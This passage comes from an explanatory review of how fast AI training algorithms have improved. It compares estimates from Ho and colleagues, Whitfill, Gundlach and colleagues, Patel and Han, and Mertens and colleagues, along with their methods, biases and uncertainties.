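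The language benchmarks have similar problems. The study treats translation error as 100 minus the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation. A good human translator who chooses different words also scores below 100, so the projected $10^36 cost of reaching a 10% "error" is for a closer match to the reference wording than any user needs. On SQuAD, models had already passed the human score by 2020.

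Object detection departed furthest from the projections. Cutting the error from 46.7% in 2020 to 38.7% was projected to take about 10,000 times the compute, or 10^27 FLOP and $10 billion. The revision's estimate for 38.7% was 10^22 FLOP and about $100,000. Since error and cost both fell, more compute cannot explain the improvement. Better methods must account for much of it, unless the original trend line was wrong, which is quite possible given that it explained only 29% of the variation among 33 models. Running a detector also now takes little compute. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes one that scores 57.5 on MS COCO and takes 11.8 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA T4 chip. The best detector of any speed in the 2020 study scored 53.3.

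Researchers also began training models for more than one task. The 2021 article had expressed doubt that one system could serve many purposes, because image models did much worse when objects appeared in unfamiliar poses. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, already partly answered that doubt. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), it matched ResNet-50, a standard model, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images, and the researchers tested it on more than 30 datasets. Training CLIP probably took over 1,000 times the compute of a comparable earlier system, but its developer could spread that compute over many uses, whereas the projections attribute all of it to one benchmark.

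Spreading the cost also helps to explain why budgets grew so much more than the researchers expected. OpenAI spent more than $4 million training the language model GPT-3, then found a mistake in its work but decided that retraining was too expensive. In 2021 the researchers took this as a sign that money was already running short. Developers have since spent far more than that on single models, but larger budgets only delay the problem. If the compute required grows with the 12.1th power of performance, 1,000 times the compute lowers the error by about 43%. A company with millions of paying users may find that worth a billion dollars, but a laboratory that only wants a better ImageNet score is unlikely to.

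## How fast have training algorithms for language models improved?

On ImageNet, better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months. In 2024, Ho and colleagues measured the same thing for language models and found a halving about every eight months. Later work on AI progress usually starts from that figure, although its margin of error is wide and one of the assumptions behind it is doubtful.

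The study measures progress in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later improvements (post-training), such as fine-tuning or getting a model to reason step by step before it answers.

### From a scaling law to a doubling time

The starting point is Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. Ho and colleagues assume that better methods have the same effect as extra parameters and extra text. A model trained t years after some reference date then performs as if it had these effective quantities:

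N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

If g_D is 0.7, for example, a given amount of text is worth twice as much as it was a year earlier, because e^0.7 is about 2. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−r_N × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−r_D × t)

where r_N = α × g_N and r_D = β × g_D. Each error term now shrinks when developers add resources and also, at a constant rate, as time passes. The regression estimates α, β, r_N and r_D, and the growth rates follow by division: g_N = r_N/α and g_D = r_D/β. An exponent that is too small therefore makes progress look too fast.

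Anything that grows as e^(g × t) doubles when g × t reaches ln 2, or about 0.693. The two doubling times are therefore:

T_N = (α/r_N) × ln 2

T_D = (β/r_D) × ln 2

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, and its growth rate is the sum g_N + g_D. In terms of doubling times:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

The fitted values were 0.068 for α, 0.004 for r_N, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for r_D. At these values, effective parameters grow by only 6% a year and double in about 12 years. Effective data grow 2.5-fold a year and double in about nine months. Together, these rates mean that effective compute doubles every 8.7 months.

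By these estimates, almost all the progress came from getting more out of the text, but the data do not firmly support that conclusion because neither r_N nor r_D is statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, a high value of one came with a low value of the other, so their sum was estimated much more precisely than either value alone.

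### The data and the estimate

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 of them themselves. They could use about 231 models, which had a known publication date, size, amount of training text and score on at least one of three standard text collections (WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank). The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers with many models would not dominate.

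The formula could take many reasonable forms. For instance, the exponents might differ between text collections, or progress might affect only the use of data. The researchers tried 15 versions, each with six strengths of regularisation, for a total of 90 specifications. They compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they fitted the formula to every model but one, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for each model. The version they chose lets A and B differ between the text collections but keeps the exponents and the rates of progress the same. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses. Another version predicted very slightly better but needed two more parameters.

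The preferred version gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold improvement a year (2^(12/8.4)), with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Pooling the ten best specifications gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Ho and colleagues revised their estimates when the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024. That version gives a halving time for the compute needed of 6.1 months in the preferred specification and 7.5 months across all specifications, equivalent to 3.9-fold and 3.0-fold improvements a year. The published abstract still gives "approximately every 8 months", but with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year, so the study's "three times a year" figure is the middle of a very wide range.

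The study's best-known estimate is that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. The period starts in 2014 because that is the year of the earliest model in the data whose training compute is known, and the estimate uses the pooled doubling time. A 22,000-fold gain is about 14.4 doublings, which would take nine years at 7.5 months per doubling, 9.4 years at 7.8 months, and 9.6 years at eight months, or 2.83-fold a year. The full data span eleven years, over which growth of 2.83-fold a year would give a gain of about 93,000.

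Nobody has observed a gain of that size. Ho and colleagues note that their data include no saving as large as 10,000-fold, and that the figure does not show that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a very large old one.

### Compute, algorithms and the transformer

Physical compute grew much faster than algorithms improved. Training compute doubled about every six months, which the study rounds to a millionfold increase since 2014. Multiplying that by the 22,000-fold improvement in algorithms gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Physical compute accounts for about 58% of this growth on a logarithmic scale.

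A second calculation attributes less of the improvement to algorithms. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that measures each factor's average contribution across every possible order of adding the factors. Ho and colleagues applied the method to pairs of well-known models and attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more text, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Algorithms account for about 19% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, but only 7% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. The second share is smaller because developers had begun to enlarge their models so quickly that the same rate of algorithmic progress made up less of the total.

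The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one token at a time, while a transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once. To estimate its value, the researchers added a term to the formula that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion, and fitted it to 103 transformers and 127 other models. The estimated reduction was 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, an older design would need 7.2 times the compute to achieve the same reduction. This compute-equivalent gain has a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

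A 7.2-fold gain is about 20% of the 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The transformer's true share could be larger, because transformers are particularly good at using long passages and the study did not control for passage length in its tests. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found a 61-fold saving when a transformer replaced an older design for translation.

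### Noisy tests and better data

Researchers measure loss in different ways. Splitting words into smaller pieces lowered one older network's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, by about 30%. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to another model's training data lowered its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. If such changes became more common over time, some of the measured progress would come from how loss was measured rather than from better algorithms.

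Ho and colleagues reply that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, more than changes in testing practices plausibly could in an average year. The doubling time barely changed, to 8.0 months, when they adjusted for the size of each model's vocabulary. But a one-off change that lowers perplexity by 30% is equivalent to more than three years of progress at 10% a year, so the timing of such changes matters. They acknowledge that the switch to word pieces may exaggerate the improvement around the time of the first GPT models.

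As a cruder check, they looked for later models that matched an older one and compared their compute directly. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, while the halving time was 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM. These results do not depend on the regression and fall in roughly the same range as its estimates, but each uses only a handful of models.

The study also cannot separate better algorithms from better training data, so its measure of algorithmic progress includes progress in choosing and cleaning data. If a developer removes junk from its training data and needs half as many tokens, the formula records a doubling of effective data, just as it would if the network had learned twice as much from the same text.

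### The assumption of a smooth trend

In the formula, efficiency depends only on the date. It improves at a constant rate and is the same for every developer in a given year.

Assuming a constant rate could hide jumps, so Ho and colleagues also let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year, testing each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was slight for the other years. They found no strong evidence of an acceleration, though they had too little data to rule out a modest one.

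The assumption that all developers use equally efficient methods in a given year is harder to defend. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) allows each developer's efficiency to differ from that year's average, and shows that the estimate of progress is biased if those differences are related to how much data or compute the developer uses.

The bias can go in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, the regression attributes the effect of both on loss to the text alone. The estimate of β is then too high, and because β is in the denominator of g_D, the estimated rate of progress is too low. If developers with good methods instead use less text because they are already ahead, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high. Whitfill considers both cases plausible.

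To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave estimates of 16.5% a year when the correlation between efficiency and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

One piece of evidence suggests that the 2024 study overstated progress. Experiments that change only the amount of text put β at about 0.37, whereas the study's estimate was 0.04. If 0.37 is right and r_D is unchanged, the estimated growth rate is about nine times too high. If the same factor applied to effective compute as a whole, the doubling time would be about six and a half years instead of 8.4 months, and the gain would be 11% a year instead of 2.7-fold.

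Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and it is probably too high. The experiments estimate β for the part of the loss above E, while the 2024 study sets E to zero because its data were insufficient to estimate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible and 0.3 comes from limited text. If β is 0.37, adding 1% more text lowers the 0.3 by 0.37% but the whole loss by only about 0.055%. Fitting a formula without E would therefore give an exponent near 0.055, not far from 0.04, even with no selection bias. Omitting E would also shrink r_D in about the same proportion, so their ratio, and therefore the estimated rate of progress, would remain roughly correct. Combining an r_D from a formula without E with a β from a formula that includes it exaggerates the error.

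The 2024 study itself noted that its exponents were small and gave a different explanation. About 80% of its models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. The exponents may therefore be poorly measured for reasons unrelated to developers' choices. Selection bias is still possible, but this explanation weakens the case for a bias as large as ninefold.

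Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, conceded in a February 2026 Epoch AI article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the objection was potentially devastating. Ho still thinks the compute needed falls severalfold each year, partly because different estimation methods agree. Their agreement offers limited reassurance because Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to build. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model, allow a more direct comparison because they used the same amount of training compute. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and Ho calculates from this a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Equal compute removes one source of bias, but a model could score well on a single test because its training data resemble the questions.

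### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia articles is also a narrow measure of what recent models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work, linked 38 benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted this formula:

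score = σ(s × (C − d))

C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, s determines how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula puts all the models on one scale, even those never tested on the same benchmark.

The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

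C = k × ln(F) + b

Better methods raise b, the part of a model's capability that doesn't depend on compute. To find k, the rate at which capability rises with the natural log of compute, the researchers used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation has four sizes built with the same data and methods, so differences in capability within it should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six a year, or e^(0.297/0.168).

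Measuring k within one developer's generation avoids part of Whitfill's problem, because differences between developers cannot distort it. However, the result depends on 12 models. The first LLaMA generation implies a fivefold gain a year, the second fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the LLaMA 3.1 estimate differs so much. Their overall range is 1 to 50.

Other choices also moved the central figure. Estimating k from all the models with known compute lowered it to between 2.7 and 3.5. This approach is biased downwards because, like the simpler ImageNet regression, it counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. Following the models with the most efficient methods, which were not always the most capable, raised the figure to nine.

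Another approach is to draw a line through the models that reach a given score with less and less compute. With few models, the resulting estimate can be far off. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain recurred every month for a year, the total gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used lines of this kind for models from 2023 to 2025 and found gains of 16- to 60-fold a year, including post-training. It measures how quickly later developers can match an existing capability. A commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Removing two data points lowered the estimate from about 58-fold a year to 44-fold (slopes of 1.76 and 1.64 powers of ten). The median across capability levels, about 16-fold,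 did not change.

In the February 2026 article, Ho's own best guess was that algorithms improve tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Stage of training | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 preprint | Loss on three text collections | Pre-training | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
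| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | Mostly pre-training | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from several studies | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The rows of the table measure different things, so the rise from top to bottom is not good evidence that progress has accelerated. A developer can raise a model's benchmark scores by training it on material that resembles the questions, or by teaching it to reason at length, without making it any better at predicting Wikipedia text. Developers also rarely disclose how much compute they use for post-training. When a study counts the benefits of post-training but not all of its compute, the gain in efficiency looks larger than it was.

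Writers on AI policy use different figures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two- to sixfold a year from the 2024 study, whereas *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still used the 8.4-month doubling time in October 2026, partly because it is close to the rate for image recognition and to an estimate of how fast the price of running models falls after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

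If efficiency improved tenfold a year, as the higher estimates imply, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that network design alone could explain such a gain, since the two models' designs are not so different. Ho suspects that most of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other models, and that some came from a few inventions that save more compute in larger training runs.

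## Do better algorithms help more when more computing power is used?

Some training methods save a larger share of the compute in a big run than in a small one. As developers enlarge their models each year, the saving from such a method grows even if nobody invents anything new. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined how much of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain could have arisen this way.

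Ho and colleagues had based their estimate on published results. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at FutureTech, trained small language models with old and new methods and extrapolated the differences to the size of recent training runs. They accounted for a gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023 and attributed 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with compute. The paper's first version, from November 2025, gave a figure of 6,930-fold, which some later work still uses.

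### The gain as a function of compute

Ho and colleagues gave the transformer a single compute-equivalent gain of 7.2. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method with compute C produces as good a model as the new method with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at C.

Suppose that the loss under each method follows a power law with the same irreducible loss, E:

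L − E = A × C^(−α)

where A and α differ between the methods. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that the old method needs to match the new one:

C_old / C_new = k × C_new^(α_new/α_old − 1)

Here k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the power on the right is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, its loss falls faster and the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for an older kind of network and 0.093 for a modern transformer. That makes the power about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

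### Replacing one part at a time

To measure the effect of individual inventions, the researchers took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one part for an older alternative. They retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer part | Older part | Gain |
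|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

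Each of these gains is less than twofold, and their combined gain is smaller than their product. The researchers built a "retro" transformer with four older parts, which would have needed 3.55 times the compute if the separate gains multiplied, but it needed only 1.33 times. Going all the way back to the older kind of network should have needed 21.7 times the compute but needed 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. An old part works badly with new parts that don't suit it, so swapping parts one by one exaggerates how much each improvement contributes.

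The size of this effect depends on the comparison method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is not so far below 3.55.

For improvements they did not test, the researchers took rough estimates from other papers: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Multiplying the three estimates together and then by 7.9 gives about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

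### The transformer's growing advantage

The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers of many sizes on the same web text and fitted a power law to each, with an irreducible loss of 1.9.

The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible level (the same loss of 5.3 as before) and 29 at a loss of 2.5 above it. Extrapolating to the compute of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77.

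Most of the change in slope therefore came with the transformer itself. Gundlach and colleagues treat the later parts as independent of scale because 0.089 and 0.093 are so close. But even that small difference, if real, would roughly double the gain from the later parts as compute grows from 10^15 FLOP to the level of the largest runs of 2023.

Results from 2017 offer a partial check on the extrapolation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses the compute figures that the original transformer paper reported for several translation systems. The basic transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German system with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold saving. A larger transformer matched the best earlier English-to-French system with about a fiftieth of the compute. These gains are smaller than 77 but much larger than 7.9, which is consistent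 with the advantage growing with scale. The comparison is loose because the task was different and the earlier systems were convolutional networks, not LSTMs.

Earlier research on exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers had a steeper exponent than LSTMs, and a study of translation in which transformers and LSTM-transformer hybrids had nearly the same exponent.

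### Dividing compute between the model and its text

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers spent a compute budget. With a fixed number of FLOP, they can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at similar rates, which became known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained with it.

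Gundlach and colleagues compared the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules by calculation, using the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on about 43 billion tokens. The shortage of text adds 0.43 to the loss, and the limited size of the model adds 0.09. The Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The shortage of text then adds 0.24 and the limited model size adds 0.19, so the total loss falls from 2.22 to 2.12. A developer using the Chinchilla rule could reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute.

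The rules nearly coincide at about 10^19 FLOP. They prescribe different growth rates, so they differ more in larger runs, and by 2 × 10^23 FLOP the gain from switching is about ninefold. This calculation assumes that developers had followed the Kaplan rule exactly, and those who already used more text than it prescribed had less to gain.

### Reconstructing the gain up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023:

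| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The 2.6 is the product of a gain of roughly 1.3 from the newer transformer parts and an assumed twofold gain from mixture of experts. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together give a gain of about 20-fold. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would give a 32-fold gain in a decade, so better hardware may have mattered more than better algorithms for small models.

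The reconstructed gain of 3,360-fold is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, errors in the exponents and many small inventions could make up the difference. But the two totals cover different periods. The reconstructed gain took eleven years, an average of 2.1-fold a year. Over the same eleven years, Ho and colleagues' rate gives a gain of about 93,000-fold, 28 times the reconstructed one.

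*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the 2.6 figure, which works out to about 9% a year, as one of its estimates of progress in efficiency. That is probably too low for progress that does not depend on scale, because the figure leaves out better data and tokenisation.

### The choice of baseline

Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer that trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year by the same method but with more compute each time. They calculate that, compared with LSTMs, its algorithms would seem to improve by 63% a year. The formula above gives the same result if compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, since 3.5^0.39 is about 1.63. Compared with ordinary transformers, the gain would stay twofold from year to year, so the measured rate of progress would be zero.

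Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. That goes a little too far because, if the extrapolation is right, a developer in 2023 needed far less compute than an LSTM of the same quality would have taken. But much of that saving came from using a 2017 invention in larger runs, so the halving time is a poor measure of how quickly researchers were finding new methods.

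The zero also depends on assuming that mixture of experts gives a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, since the higher estimate is for the run that used less compute. If the gain does grow with compute, progress measured against ordinary transformers would be above zero, and scale-dependent changes would account for more than 88% of the total.

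### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. At 40 tokens per parameter, training them used roughly 2 × 10^17 and 10^17 FLOP, respectively. Even the 29-fold gain requires extrapolating the LSTM's trend about tenfold beyond the data. For the 2023 figure, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times the compute of a 2023 transformer to match it. That is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM in the experiments used.

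Small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimated gain when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they did not hold that loss fixed, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this range is less informative because the altered curves no longer match the experiments.

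The LSTM's exponent is more doubtful than the transformer's. Another research group had measured transformer exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 in a similar set-up, close to the 0.093 found here, but there was little earlier work on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse at every size. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might find settings that let LSTMs scale better. Researchers had similarly long thought plain gradient descent much worse than newer optimisers for training transformers, until better settings nearly closed the gap.

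The shape of the networks may matter too. The transformers gained layers as they grew, while the LSTMs always had one. The dimensions in the paper imply that about 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters stored its vocabulary, leaving only about 1 million to process the text, compared with about 16 million in the largest transformer. Enlarging the LSTMs differently might give a steeper slope and reduce the 352-fold gain. However, the training passages were only 128 tokens long, and longer ones might have favoured the transformers and increased the gain.

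In the February 2026 Epoch AI article, Ho, whose estimate the study set out to explain, found the argument for scale dependence plausible but objected to extrapolating over five orders of magnitude from a single paper. After speaking with Gundlach, Ho reported that the team had been short of computing power, and called for similar but larger experiments. Until someone runs them, the evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number for 2023.

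### Better data and reinforcement learning

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, experimented with training data, which Gundlach and colleagues had not done. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 FLOP. All the recipes were transformers, so the experiment covers only progress made after transformers had replaced LSTMs. They judged the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text.

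Newer data gave a 12-fold gain over the six years, and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Progress in recipes was slow at this scale, as Gundlach and colleagues had found, but progress in data was much faster than their threefold estimate. When Patel and Han changed both at once, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period. Multiplying the separate gains would again give too high a total, 44-fold.

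Patel and Han warn that their models may have been too small to benefit from many of the newer recipes. They also point out that much research on model design aimed to make large runs possible at all. Training becomes unstable as models grow, and a change that prevents a large run from failing may save no compute in a small one. A compute-equivalent gain does not capture this benefit well, because no amount of extra compute helps an old method that breaks down.

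Gains from better data may shrink as compute grows. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits more from carefully chosen text than a large one, which can learn from almost everything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small runs but became harmful with enough compute. If that holds generally, the 12-fold gain would be smaller for the largest models.

Byrnes offers a rough check at a fixed level of performance. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 with nanochat, a small open project. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed sixfold, better learning algorithms fivefold, engineering 2.5-fold and better data eightfold. So the cost could have fallen this much even if the learning algorithms themselves improved slowly.

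The reconstruction also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers and has driven much of the progress since. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to help larger models more, because a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward, and because small models stop improving sooner. Nobody has yet measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training.

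### Sanderson and colleagues' experiments

Six months before the FutureTech paper, Sanderson and colleagues had also divided inventions into those that help at every scale and those that need large amounts of compute. They tested several of them on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Change | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others | 0.52 | 0.96 |
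| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored values | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster attention program together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues classed the two attention methods as dependent on compute because they did better in the larger model. But neither gain exceeded 1, so the experiment did not show that either method saved compute. The changes that were supposed to help equally at every scale lost much of their advantage in the larger model, and the gain from the combination fell by nearly half.

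Both sizes of model trained for 50,000 steps, while full training takes about 600,000, so some of these differences may reflect the stage of training. The larger model's results are also inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the unmodified model, so its gain should be at least 1 by the study's definition, but the reported gain is 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem. The experiments therefore add little to the case for scale dependence, and the savings that Sanderson and colleagues calculated from the 2017 translation results are better evidence.

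### Why the gains might favour large runs

A method that helps only in large runs can look useless in a small experiment, so researchers with little compute may discard it. Forethought argues that such methods become easier to find as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss the difference.

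Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that a single multiplier misrepresents past progress, but suggest that developers' incentives may have caused the pattern. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well in large runs and had much less reason to look for ones that make the most of small runs. If compute had been fixed, researchers might have found more methods suited to small runs. The slow progress of small models since 2012 would then underestimate what is possible once compute stops growing.

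## Can developers with less computing power catch up?

Methods that save the most compute in large runs favour the developers who can afford such runs. Yet small models have also improved quickly, and developers with modest budgets keep matching systems that led the field months earlier. Two FutureTech papers seem to disagree about where this leads. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, which suggests that developers without it will fall behind. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the leaders' advantage will shrink until extra spending gains them very little.

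### Separating compute from know-how

Mertens and colleagues collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. They fitted this regression:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, so the left side is the log-odds of a right answer. C is training compute. The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The developer effect measures how much better one company does than others with the same compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The model effect is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

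The fitted β was 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. To convert any other effect into compute, the researchers calculate how much extra compute would raise the score equally:

compute factor = 10^(effect / β)

A developer in the latest period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, needed about 7.5 times less compute to reach the same score than one in the first period, around early 2023. This figure comes from dividing the latest period's effect, 0.692, by 0.789, which gives 0.877, and raising 10 to that power. Microsoft's developer effect makes it about 61 times as efficient as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek's makes it only 2.3 times as efficient. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for date, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

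Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. The 80% to 90% refers to the very best models. Mertens and colleagues compared the top model of the first period with that of the last, and did the same for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15%:

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
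|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, more than enough to account for all of the improvement there. Below the frontier, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared and private know-how contributed about equally to that drop.

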